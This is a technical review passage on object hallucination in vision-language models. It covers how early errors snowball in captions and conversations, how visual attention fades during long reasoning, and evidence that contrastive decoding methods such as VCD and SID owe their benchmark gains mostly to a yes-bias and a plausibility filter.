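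Rohrbach and colleagues tested how a wrong word affects the rest of a sentence by blocking TopDown from naming any of the 80 MSCOCO objects that were absent from the image. The blocked and unblocked versions wrote identical words up to the first hallucination. After it, their words differed 47.3% of the time. In some captions one hallucination led to another, such as an invented cat followed by an invented chair, or an invented dog followed by an invented frisbee. But the unblocked model's later words weren't always wrong. In one case it mistook an animal for a cat and then correctly mentioned a frisbee, which the blocked version left out.

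### Training the direct path from image to word

The image can influence a word directly, or it can influence the preceding words, which then influence the word. *See or Guess* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats these as a direct and an indirect effect, where the preceding words correspond to the aspirin in Pearl's example.

To measure the two effects, Cao and colleagues cover one object in a photo with a black mask. In their example, the original caption describes a man training a black poodle. With the poodle masked, the model writes "A man in a yellow shirt is stretching in a field". They then compare the probability of "black poodle" under different combinations of image and preceding words:

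total effect = log P(full image, original words) − log P(masked image, new words)

natural direct effect = log P(full image, new words) − log P(masked image, new words)

The original words are those before "black poodle" in the first caption. The new words come from the caption of the masked photo, and the method averages over every position in that caption.

Suppose the probability of "black poodle" is 40% with the full image and the original words, 10% with the full image and the new words, and 5% with the masked image and the new words. The total effect is log(40/5), about 2.1, and the direct effect is log(10/5), about 0.7. The other 1.4 comes through the preceding words, since "training a" already makes a dog likely.

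Training rewards the model for increasing one of these effects, in addition to the usual objective of predicting human captions. A model can increase the total effect by learning that "training a" leads to "poodle", which strengthens the text route, but this doesn't increase the direct effect because the preceding words are the same in both of its terms.

Cao and colleagues tested both versions on masked photos, counting how often the caption still named the hidden object:

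| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | With total effect | With direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap, Flickr30k | 20.5% | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| BLIP, Flickr30k | 12.1% | 10.2% | 9.5% |
| BLIP2, Flickr30k | 8.0% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| ClipCap, MSCOCO | 64.1% | 63.6% | 63.0% |
| BLIP, MSCOCO | 33.7% | 31.1% | 30.4% |
| BLIP2, MSCOCO | 30.3% | 29.6% | 29.3% |

The direct effect did better than the other version every time, as the theory predicts, but by at most 0.7 percentage points. Neither version came close to stopping the guesses. Caption quality on ordinary photos hardly changed. With the direct effect, BLIP's score on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, went from 153.4 to 153.7 on MSCOCO.

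The remaining guesses may come from the image rather than the preceding words. For example, a river in the photo can suggest a man on the bank. The models were also trained and tested with black masks, so part of the gain may come from learning what a black rectangle means.

### Why mistakes come late in a caption

Hallucinations become more common as a caption goes on, as we would expect if earlier errors lead to later ones. *IKOD* (2025) reports that in eight models, hallucinated objects appeared 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption than real ones. Attention to the image was also up to 9.7% lower when the models generated hallucinated objects, which *IKOD* attributes to the growing amount of text.

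In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that the model runs out of real things to describe. When they added two accurate sentences about the image to the prompt and asked the model to describe other details, hallucinations came earlier in the response. Adding more accurate sentences brought them earlier still. Cropping the photo to its central third, which leaves fewer objects to mention, had the same effect, and neither change introduced a false sentence.

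Zheng and colleagues also used five different prompts to ask for a description of each image. About 70% of the hallucinated mentions were of objects that appeared in more than one of the five descriptions. Chains of errors that began with a chance mistake would probably vary more, so something about the image seems to suggest the same absent object each time.

The style of the earlier text also matters. *CONCOR* (2026) took captions whose first sentence was free of hallucinations and continued them from either a neutral opening or one with extra adjectives and colours but no new objects. Of 120 continuations, 20% contained a hallucination after the neutral opening and 32% after the descriptive one. The descriptive opening led the models to mention more objects (195 against 135) but did not make each mention less reliable, since about 24% were wrong in both cases.

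Attention to the image is a poor sign of hallucination once an object's position in the caption is taken into account. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) analysed LLaVA-1.5's captions for 5,000 images. On average, real objects received more image attention than hallucinated ones, but at most positions hallucinated objects received as much or more.

This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Suppose early words give the image 10 units of attention for real objects and 11 for hallucinated ones, and late words give it 4 and 5. If 90% of real objects but only 20% of hallucinated ones come early, the averages are 9.4 and 6.2. Real objects have the higher average only because they come earlier. Repetition has the opposite effect, raising the average for hallucinated objects at a given position. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object, and hallucinated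 objects are more often first mentions because models repeat real objects more. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the gap largely disappeared.

### Correcting an early sentence

Errors may still spread, and a more direct test is to remove one and see what follows. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with image captions in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*. They write in the abstract that hallucinations arise mainly early in generation, but in their data on 300 MSCOCO images, hallucinations become more frequent until the last tenth of the caption, where models tend to describe atmosphere instead of objects.

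To test whether hallucinations in one sentence lead to more in later ones, researchers sampled five versions of a sentence, used an object detector to find one without hallucinations, and let the model continue from there. Replacing only the second sentence made hallucinated objects less likely in the later sentences and real ones more likely. Replacing only the third had a similar effect. This is good evidence that they do, although the replacement sentence could differ from the original in ways other than accuracy.

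Applying the check to every sentence lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with a hallucination from 52.7% to 33.5% on Object HalBench, a captioning test. It also slowed the model down, because each sentence had to be sampled several times. Peng and colleagues therefore moved the correction into training, with a method called SENTINEL:

1. The model samples several possible next sentences for an image and the caption so far.
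2. A parser lists the objects in each sentence, and two detectors look for them in the image. An object counts as hallucinated if both detectors miss it and as real if both find it. The method ignores objects on which they disagree.
3. A sentence without hallucinations and a sentence with one form a preference pair.
4. The good sentence joins the caption, and the process repeats.

The good sentence should preferably mention something already in the caption, so that it continues the description naturally. About 4,000 images gave 8,600 pairs. The model then learns from them by direct preference optimization, which minimizes:

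loss = −log σ( β [ log (P(good) / P₀(good)) − log (P(bad) / P₀(bad)) ] )

P is a sentence's probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is its probability under the original model, both given the image, the prompt and the same preceding sentences. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, scales the difference. The loss falls when the good sentence gains probability relative to the bad one.

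After training, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 4.3% of its responses on Object HalBench. On AMBER, another captioning test, that rate fell from 35.5% to 14.6%. The model kept its general ability. Its accuracy on VQAv2 went from 78.5% to 78.4%, and its MM-Vet score rose from 31.0 to 32.6.

Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to stopping errors at their first occurrence. They tested this by varying the preceding sentences in the training pairs. The hallucination rate was 4.3% when those sentences were free of hallucinations, 8.6% when they were the model's ordinary output, and 14.3% when they contained hallucinations. Clean context clearly helped, but most of the drop from 52.7% happened even with hallucinated context, so the model must also have learned to avoid doubtful objects whatever came before. The quality of the labels mattered about as much. In a separate comparison, training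 with a single detector left hallucinations in 12.3% or 14.3% of responses, depending on the detector, while training with both left them in 6.6%.

### Planting a false statement in a conversation

In a conversation, a model's error can persist into its later answers. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked three models, including GPT-4V, to describe images and then asked each about something it had hallucinated. On questions that a model could answer correctly without the earlier conversation, more than 59% of its answers within the conversation repeated the hallucination.

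For a larger test, they used ChatGPT to write false image descriptions for 4,973 questions and presented each one as the model's own earlier reply. They also tried a true description and an irrelevant exchange:

| Model | Question alone | After a true description | After an irrelevant exchange | After a false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71% | 89% | 65% | 15% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72% | 91% | 70% | 15% |
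| CogVLM | 75% | 93% | 75% | 3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 78% | 88% | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-4V | 60% | not reported | not reported | 52% |

The irrelevant exchange did little harm, so the extra text itself isn't the problem. Giving LLaVA a larger language model didn't help. GPT-4V was misled much less and sometimes corrected the false description, though its accuracy on the question alone was low, partly because it refused to answer about 12% of the time.

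These models are old, and the setup favours the text because the description states the wrong answer outright while the image needs interpreting, as in the experiments by Barua and colleagues. A planted reply is also more like a false prompt than a real mistake, because the model didn't write it. An experimenter would have to put the same sentence in the model's reply and in the user's message to learn whether models rely more on their own words than on a user's.

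Zhong and colleagues' remedy, residual visual decoding, blends two sets of logits:

new logits = α × logits without the conversation + (1 − α) × logits with it

Both runs include the image and the current question. The weight α grows when removing the image would change the answer, so answers to questions about the image rely less on the conversation. This weighting raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy after a false description from 15% to 33%, still less than half its accuracy without the false description. Telling the model to answer from the image lowered accuracy slightly, from 15% to 13%. The weighting interfered little with legitimate use of the conversation. The model's accuracy at recalling a six-digit number from its earlier reply fell from 92.8% to 91.5%.

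### Attention during long reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often hundreds of tokens, before they answer. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of these tokens and then declines, while attention to the generated text keeps rising. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) marked the parts of 900 images that were needed to answer a question. In three models, attention to those parts fell by 53% to 91% on average between the start of the reasoning and the end of the answer.

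The image's share of attention declines partly because attention weights sum to 1 and each generated token takes some of that total. If 256 image tokens and 50 text tokens all receive equal weight, the image gets 84%. After another 1,000 generated tokens, it gets 20%, even though each image token matches the query as well as before.

Both a model's attention to the image and its dependence on the image can fade as it writes. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) scored how much each word of a caption depended on the image, and LLaVA's average fell from 0.39 in the first half of the caption to 0.07 in the second. According to *ReGround* (2026), earlier work on the decoding method M3ID had measured a similar decline.

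In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave QVQ-72B, a reasoning model, maths problems with figures and removed the image partway through its reasoning. They excluded the 31% of problems that the model could solve from the text alone. Accuracy was 43.1% with the image throughout and 40.9% when they removed it halfway. Removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

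Sun and colleagues call this "visual forgetting" and blame it for hallucinations. But it may also be sensible for a model to rely on text that already records what it needs from the image, just as a student who has copied the side lengths of a triangle no longer needs the diagram. *Visual Thoughts* (2025) similarly describes written reasoning as a cache of visual information. Osaka and colleagues' result with the written list of objects fits this reading, because blocking the image did no harm when the text already contained the necessary information. Relying on the text becomes a problem when the text describes the image incorrectly.

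### Saying "let me check the image again"

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, made the notes wrong by changing the image. They let a model reason about one image, then swapped in a similar one with a different correct answer and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning. A model that really checked would notice that the notes no longer fitted. They built 800 image pairs for this, mostly maths figures. In a further condition, the request to look again came from the user in a new message:

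| Model | New image alone | Swap, model's own reminder | Swap, user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69% | 47% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76% | 37% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81% | 61% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 89% | 34% | 85% |

The "Thinking" versions, which have extra training for long reasoning, did worst after their own reminder, and the largest was no better than the smallest. Keeping more of the old reasoning steadily lowered accuracy. A user's request restored most of the lost accuracy even with all of the old reasoning in place, so the models could still use the new image, but their own reminder didn't make them do so.

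Doubling the attention weights on image tokens after the swap raised the 8B Thinking model from 37% to 55%, so low attention was part of the cause here, unlike in the captions that Zohrabi and colleagues analysed. It can't be the whole cause, because the user's request helped more. A new message may also lead the model to start the problem over instead of continuing its old argument.

Images don't normally change in the middle of an answer, so these accuracy figures don't estimate how often the model makes mistakes in everyday use. The swap shows that when the model's reasoning contains a visual mistake, the model will probably build on it, even after writing that it will look again.

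### Whether more reasoning means more hallucination

Liu, Xu and colleagues (*More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. All eight hallucinated more than their base models on five tests of perception. Either the extra training or the longer answers could explain this, so the researchers also varied the length of the reasoning within each model. Accuracy generally rose and then fell as the reasoning grew longer. The models did best on perception tasks with short or moderate reasoning, and on maths with longer reasoning. They did worse on both when the reasoning was left empty.

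Long reasoning is not harmful in itself, and fading attention is not the only suspected cause of hallucinations. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) names "divergent thinking" as a key cause. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that reasoning free of hallucinations almost always led to an answer free of them, which suggests that the accuracy of the reasoning matters more than how often the model returns to the image. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), showing the image again at intervals improved on ordinary reasoning by only about 1.5%.

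Raghu and Pandev found that when a question required repeated reference to the image, confident answers with little visual attention were more likely to be wrong. The same pattern was harmless on symbolic problems, where the model can work from what it has written down. They used this finding to decide when to reject an answer for lack of visual attention. When they kept 90% of answers, the error rate fell by up to 1.9 percentage points on the tasks that needed the image, but the same rule made results worse on symbolic problems.

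## Changing the input and subtracting the text-driven answer

Contrastive decoding is meant to block text shortcuts without retraining the model. For every token, the model runs twice, once normally and once with a degraded input, and the method subtracts part of the degraded run's logits from the normal ones. If the degraded run reflects what the model would answer from text alone, the subtraction should give the image more influence on the answer. Several such methods raised POPE scores when they came out, but researchers have since traced most of those gains to other effects.

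### The subtraction step by step

The technique began with text-only models. As *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) explains, it originally compared a strong "expert" model with a weak "amateur" one and amplified what only the expert did well. In a vision-language model, the amateur is usually the same model with a worse input. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, used a noisy copy of the image. Their method, VCD, chooses each token as follows:

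1. The model computes logits from the original image, the prompt and the generated text.
2. It computes them again with the noisy image and the same text.
3. The method combines the two: new logit = (1 + α) × normal logit − α × degraded logit.
4. It discards every token whose probability in the normal run is less than β times that of the most probable token. This filter is called the adaptive plausibility constraint.
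5. The softmax turns the remaining logits into probabilities, and the model picks a token.

Leng and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.1. The formula in step 3 equals normal + α × (normal − degraded). The difference in brackets approximates the total indirect effect that Niu and colleagues computed.

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a yellow bus and asks "What colour is this London bus?" With invented logits, the calculation might look like this:

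| Token | Normal logit | Degraded logit | New logit | Normal probability | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 51% | 19% |
| yellow | 2.8 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 42% | 78% |
| white | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 7% | 2% |
| lemon | −2.0 | −9.0 | 5.0 | 0.3% | removed |

In the normal run, "red" scores slightly higher than "yellow". Adding noise to the photo hardly changes the score for "red", which comes from the word "London", but it lowers the score for "yellow" by 1.8 because that answer depends on the photo. After the subtraction, "yellow" scores higher than "red".

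"Lemon" shows why the constraint is necessary. It scores poorly in both runs, but its score is so much lower in the degraded run that the subtraction gives it the highest logit. The constraint removes it because its probability in the normal run is far below a tenth of 51%.

The example works only because the noise lowers "yellow" more than it lowers "red". The subtraction changes the lead of "yellow" over "red" by α times the difference between the two drops, which is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 here. If the noise had lowered "red" more, the same formula would have strengthened the wrong answer.

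### Noise, bad instructions and missing image tokens

Leng and colleagues chose noise because it seemed to bring out the language prior. As they added more noise to a picture of a black banana, "black" became less probable and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". With noisy images, models also more often named absent objects that are common in MSCOCO or that frequently appear with the objects in the picture.

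Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, kept the image intact and degraded the instruction. Their method, ICD, adds a prefix such as "You are a confused object detector" to the instruction in the degraded run. They tested it on InstructBLIP and miniGPT4, where a small network called a Q-Former extracts image features for the language model. In InstructBLIP the Q-Former also reads the instruction, so the prefix can change which visual information reaches the language model.

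Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, objected to both methods. They argued that noise over the whole image makes the model uncertain about everything, including the right answer, and that models often refuse to respond to a misleading instruction. Their alternative, SID, changes neither input. After the first few layers, the degraded run keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention. If the question is about a cup, the model attends to the cup, so SID keeps mostly background. The degraded run also costs less, because most layers process far fewer tokens. (M3ID, a related method, removes the image altogether.)

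All three methods improved on ordinary sampling in their first tests, shown here as accuracy on POPE questions about MSCOCO images:

| Method and model | Random split, sampling | Random split, with method | Adversarial split, sampling | Adversarial split, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD, LLaVA-1.5 | 83.3% | 87.7% | 79.0% | 80.9% |
| ICD, InstructBLIP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 75.8% | 80.9% |
| SID, LLaVA-1.5 | 84.9% | 88.8% | 78.7% | 82.6% |

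VCD's largest gains were 5.8 points of accuracy and 7.4 points of F1, both for Qwen-VL on a version of POPE that uses images from the GQA dataset.

These comparisons use sampling. When Huo and colleagues tried greedy decoding, the older methods, VCD and ICD, lost much of their advantage. On the random split, LLaVA-1.5 scored 88.8% with plain greedy decoding, 87.8% with VCD and 87.9% with ICD. On the adversarial split, VCD still helped by 1.6 points and ICD by 0.9. When Huo and colleagues sampled without the plausibility constraint, both methods did worse than ordinary sampling on both splits. They used these results to argue for SID, which did better than greedy decoding in their tests, but the results also raised the question of how much the subtraction itself contributed.

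### Changing the words and keeping the image

A noisy photo is unlike the images a model normally processes, so it may change the answer for reasons that have little to do with text. *Decoding by Perturbation* (2026) therefore leaves the image unchanged and varies the wording of the prompt. Jia, Liu and colleagues argue that small changes in wording should not change which part of the image the model attends to. In their example, a reworded question about a pair of glasses shifted the model's attention to a red hoodie, and the model answered "red".

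For each token, their method, DeP, does the following:

1. It makes three altered prompts by replacing words. If the model is fairly certain of the next token, the replacements weaken words for visual attributes. If it is uncertain, DeP substitutes words chosen to exploit associations between objects, or common words if it finds none. An object detector rejects any replacement that names something in the image.
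2. It compares the model's attention to the image across the altered prompts. Regions that get strong, steady attention count as evidence. Regions that get weak, unsteady attention count as suspicious.
3. It blurs each kind of region in turn and records how the hidden state at the current position changes. It then adds 0.2 times the contribution of the evidence regions to that state and subtracts 0.3 times the contribution of the suspicious ones.
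4. It measures how far each token's logit drifts when the wording changes, and subtracts twice that drift:

drift = average logit with altered prompts − logit with the original prompt

DeP measures the model's uncertainty as 1 / Σp², where the sum is over the probabilities p of all tokens. The result is 1 if a single token has all the probability and about 2.3 for the normal run in the bus example.

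Suppose the altered prompts raise "red" from 3.0 to an average of 3.6 and lower "yellow" from 2.8 to 2.7. Subtracting twice the drift gives 1.8 for "red" and 3.0 for "yellow". If we leave out DeP's change to the hidden state, this is the contrastive formula with α = 2 and the altered prompts as the degraded input. DeP is therefore closer to ICD than its description suggests, though it averages over several prompts that stay close to the original.

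On POPE's adversarial questions, DeP raised accuracy from 71.7% to 77.4% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 68.5% to 76.4% for InstructBLIP. LLaVA-1.5 still recognised about 90% of the objects that were present, while its rate of false "yes" answers fell from about 47% to 35%. On MMHal-Bench, DeP lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 59.4% to 49.0%. VTI, a steering method, lowered it to 51.0%, a difference of only two of the 96 questions.

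Both corrections contributed. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate was 55.2% with only the hidden-state correction and 53.1% with only the logit correction. The method requires a lot of compute, since each token takes about six runs of the model: one normal, three with altered prompts and two with blurred images.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that DeP can vary little in a prompt as general as "Describe the image in detail", because changing any word would change the task. They also acknowledge that a replacement word can introduce a new bias rather than expose an existing one.

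### A push towards "yes"

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the POPE gains of VCD, ICD and SID are unrelated to hallucination. The correct answer to half of POPE's questions is "yes", but LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to only 39% of the random questions about MSCOCO images. Any method that makes it answer "yes" more often can therefore raise its score on those questions.

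To demonstrate this, they invented two sham methods. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. All the results here use greedy decoding:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Random split, accuracy | Random split, "yes" answers | Adversarial split, accuracy | Adversarial split, "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1% | 39.2% | 83.6% | 42.6% |
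| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| SID | 87.9% | 42.4% | 82.3% | 47.9% |
| Sham prompt | 87.6% | 40.2% | 83.7% | 44.0% |
| Sham "yes" when close | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.6% | 50.1% |

The sham methods did about as well as the real ones. On adversarial questions about GQA images, the unmodified model already answered "yes" 54% of the time. VCD raised that rate to 63%, and accuracy dropped from 80.9% to 78.0%.

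Subtracting the degraded run pushes the answer towards "yes" because that run leans towards "no". With only the noisy image, the model answered "yes" to 28% of the random MSCOCO questions, compared with 39% for the original image, so noise made it overlook objects more than invent them. Yin and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA-1.5 wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a picture. As they added noise, its answer fell to three, two and then zero. The noisy runs did not reproduce the error, so VCD could not subtract it, and the model still answered four.

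When the model samples its answers, the plausibility constraint also raises scores by itself. Suppose the model gives "no", the correct answer, a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling gets this wrong about one time in eleven. With β at 0.1, the constraint removes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, here 9.12%. This rules out "yes", so the model always answers correctly.

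Yin and colleagues applied the constraint without subtraction. On random questions about GQA images, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%, compared with 85.2% for ICD, 84.9% for SID and 86.6% for VCD. VCD also scored 2.4 points higher than the constraint alone on random MSCOCO questions, but it raised the share of "yes" answers from 40% to 46%.

This is strong evidence that we can't use POPE accuracy to tell whether contrastive decoding works. It doesn't quite prove that the methods fail, since a method could push every answer towards "yes" and still push harder when the object is there.

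### Whether the subtraction finds the errors

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 9,000 POPE questions and took all the cases in which it answered "yes", of which 3,453 were right and about 260 were wrong. For each question they computed the shift, or how much the subtraction changes the logit of "yes" relative to "no" when α is 1. A useful method should push wrong "yes" answers towards "no" and leave correct ones alone.

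They measured how well the shift separates the two groups by AUROC (which they call AUC), where 0.5 means the shift doesn't distinguish them at all.

| | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.523 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| Average shift, wrong "yes" | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
| Average shift, correct "yes" | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
| Wrong "yes" answers pushed further towards "yes" | 96.5% | 25.7% | 79.7% |

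VCD's AUC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.55, so its shift may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. VCD also strengthened nearly all the wrong answers. ICD's average shift on wrong answers is in the right direction but tiny compared with the 3.16 by which "yes" typically led "no". SID has the best AUC, but only because it pushes correct answers towards "yes" more strongly than wrong ones.

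A poor AUC could mean that the test is insensitive, or that the model doesn't represent whether the object is present. Bendre and colleagues checked both. Linear classifiers predicted the object's presence from the hidden states at layer 8 of 32 with an AUC of 0.96. An artificial shift built from such a classifier scored about 0.89 on the same test. The test would also have detected a selective effect nine to 24 times smaller than the methods' actual shifts.

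They say the subtraction fails because it cancels the information about whether the object is present, most of which remains in the degraded run. This fits ICD, whose degraded run separates present from absent objects with an AUC of 0.94. It fits VCD and SID less well, because their degraded runs have clearly lost some of that information, with AUCs of only 0.78 and 0.80.

Bendre and colleagues' simplest control replaces the subtraction with a constant, adding 0.84 to the logit of "yes" on every question, whatever the image. This gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for plain greedy decoding, 85.0% for VCD and ICD, and 85.9% for SID. They chose 0.84 because it worked best on these same questions, which gives it a slight advantage. In a fairer version, they applied each method's own average shift to every question. VCD's accuracy then rose from 85.0% to 86.5% and SID's from 85.9%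 to 86.4%, while ICD's fell by 0.1 points. So on this benchmark, varying the shift from question to question made VCD and SID less accurate.

### Captions, greedy decoding and random noise

A constant can't stand in for the subtraction in a caption, where thousands of tokens compete. For captions, Bendre and colleagues compared VCD and SID with the plausibility constraint alone and with greedy decoding. These are the CHAIR-S scores on 500 MSCOCO images:

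| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint without subtraction | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best with every model, but the comparison is not perfectly matched because VCD and SID sampled their captions. The constraint alone is the better control, since VCD and SID also use it. Adding VCD's subtraction to the constraint increased hallucination in all three models, and adding SID's reduced it only in LLaVA-1.5. Yin and colleagues ran the other matched comparison, using greedy decoding throughout. CHAIR-S rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID.

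At the usual β of 0.1, the constraint makes the wording of sampled answers only slightly more like that of greedy ones. Bendre and colleagues measured the vocabulary overlap between sampled and greedy answers from LLaVA-1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the constraint raised it from 0.34 to 0.41. They conclude that the constraint turns sampling into something close to greedy decoding, which is exactly true at β = 1, when only the most probable token survives. At lower values, removing improbable tokens may reduce hallucination without making the text much like a greedy caption.

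Next they replaced the subtraction with random noise of the same average size and spread, and kept the constraint. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S was 51.4% with noise matched to VCD and 57.2% with VCD itself. It was 51.5% with noise matched to SID and 51.8% with SID itself. The noise contains no information about the image and neither method did better than it, so these results give no evidence that either method uses the image to correct captions.

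In every combination of model and method, the subtraction raised the logits of hallucinated object words in the captions more often than it lowered them. This count is biased, because a word is more likely to enter the caption if the subtraction has just raised its logit. The appendix avoids the problem by including every object word that ranks among the ten best candidates at each step. There, VCD changed the logits of real and absent objects by nearly the same amount on average. SID raised the logits of real objects more than those of absent ones in all three models. In LLaVA-1.5, it raised the logits of real objects by 0.51 on average and lowered those of absent ones by 0.19.

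Bendre and colleagues count SID as selective only in LLaVA-1.5, because in the other two models it raised the scores of most of the real objects and most of the absent ones. That standard is too strict, since in the bus example "yellow" could have risen enough to overtake "red" even if "red" had risen too. SID therefore carries some information about the image, though too little to improve captions much.

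The study's layer analysis covers only LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, its caption scores cover only the 80 MSCOCO objects, and it didn't test larger models or newer methods. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods from the following month, still describes contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination, despite the study's findings.

### Comparing real and absent objects directly

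*CONCOR*, published in November 2026, measures whether the subtraction helps the right answer more than a wrong one, which is what decided the bus example. Its main test uses 2,000 MSCOCO images, each with a multiple-choice question about which of five objects is visible. The four absent objects are one that often accompanies something in the picture, one that fits the scene, one that doesn't and one chosen at random. For a photo containing a backpack, they were a person, a dining table, a zebra and a sink.

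The benchmark takes the logits before the plausibility constraint can act, and computes:

contrastive grounding margin = (normal − degraded) for the real object − average of (normal − degraded) for the absent objects

A positive margin means that the subtraction favours the real object. A general push towards "yes" can't produce one, because "yes" isn't an option. Besides VCD, ICD and SID, the tests include AvisC, whose degraded run keeps the image tokens with unusually high attention and blanks out the rest. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

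| | Average margin | Questions with a positive margin | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | – | – | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.03 | 42% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 94% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.28 | 75% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

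VCD again fails, and a stronger subtraction makes it worse. ICD and AvisC favour the real object on almost every question, so both improve when α rises to 3. SID corrects the most errors but also introduces many, and a larger α magnifies both effects.

The four methods ranked in the same order by average margin on images from two other datasets, but individual results depend on the model. In InstructBLIP-7B, ICD's margin was slightly negative and accuracy fell from 47.2% to 41.7%, which is surprising because Wang and colleagues developed ICD partly on InstructBLIP.

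AvisC keeps the most attended image tokens and SID keeps the least attended, yet both have positive margins. Removing part of the image from the degraded run may therefore matter more than which tokens remain.

The gains in accuracy call for caution because they were measured with sampling, and a subtraction can raise sampling accuracy just by exaggerating preferences that the model already has. Suppose the degraded logits are always half the normal ones. With α at 1, the new logits are 1.5 times the normal ones, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.67. The margin would be positive whenever the model already favoured the right object, and accuracy would rise, but no greedy answer would change. A comparison with greedy decoding would show how much of the gain for ICD, SID and AvisC comes from this effect.

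The best method on these questions also did not reduce hallucinations in free-form descriptions. On AMBER, 46.4% of LLaVA-1.5's responses contained a hallucination without subtraction, compared with 48.0% with AvisC, 46.4% with VCD, 40.2% with ICD and 39.0% with SID. Part of the reason seems to be the opening words the methods lead the model to write. When the unmodified model continued from an opening written with AvisC, its hallucination rate was 23.3%, compared with 21.3% after its own opening. Openings from the other three methods raised the rate by about 1.2 points.

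### Flaws in the methods or in the idea

The case against VCD is strong. Bendre and colleagues and *CONCOR* used different questions and measures, and both found that VCD's subtraction hardly distinguishes real objects from absent ones. Yin and colleagues' explanation is convincing for questions about whether an object is present. Subtraction works only if the degraded run repeats the text-driven error, but a noisy photo often produces a different answer.

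For SID, the two studies agree better than their conclusions suggest. Its AUC of 0.69 means that a correct "yes" gets a larger push towards "yes" than an incorrect one about 69% of the time, and *CONCOR* finds that the subtraction favours the real object on 75% of questions. On POPE, SID also adds a general push towards "yes", which worsens the result. That push cancels out when objects compete with one another. Removing SID's average shift first might therefore improve its performance on yes/no questions, although the weak AUC limits the possible gain.

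None of these tests covers the errors that subtraction should fix best. Their prompts contain no false claims, and many of their errors may come from the image, as when a model sees a bus and reports a traffic light that isn't there. Subtracting the text-driven answer can't correct an error that the text didn't cause. A fairer test would be a prompt such as "Describe the purple banana", which Rudman and colleagues used with a picture of a yellow one. Blurring the banana should leave "purple" almost as likely as before and make "yellow" less likely, as the formula requires. Niu and colleagues' evidence comes closer, since their questions do have misleading language priors, but a shift in the balance of yes/no answers may explain part of their gain too.

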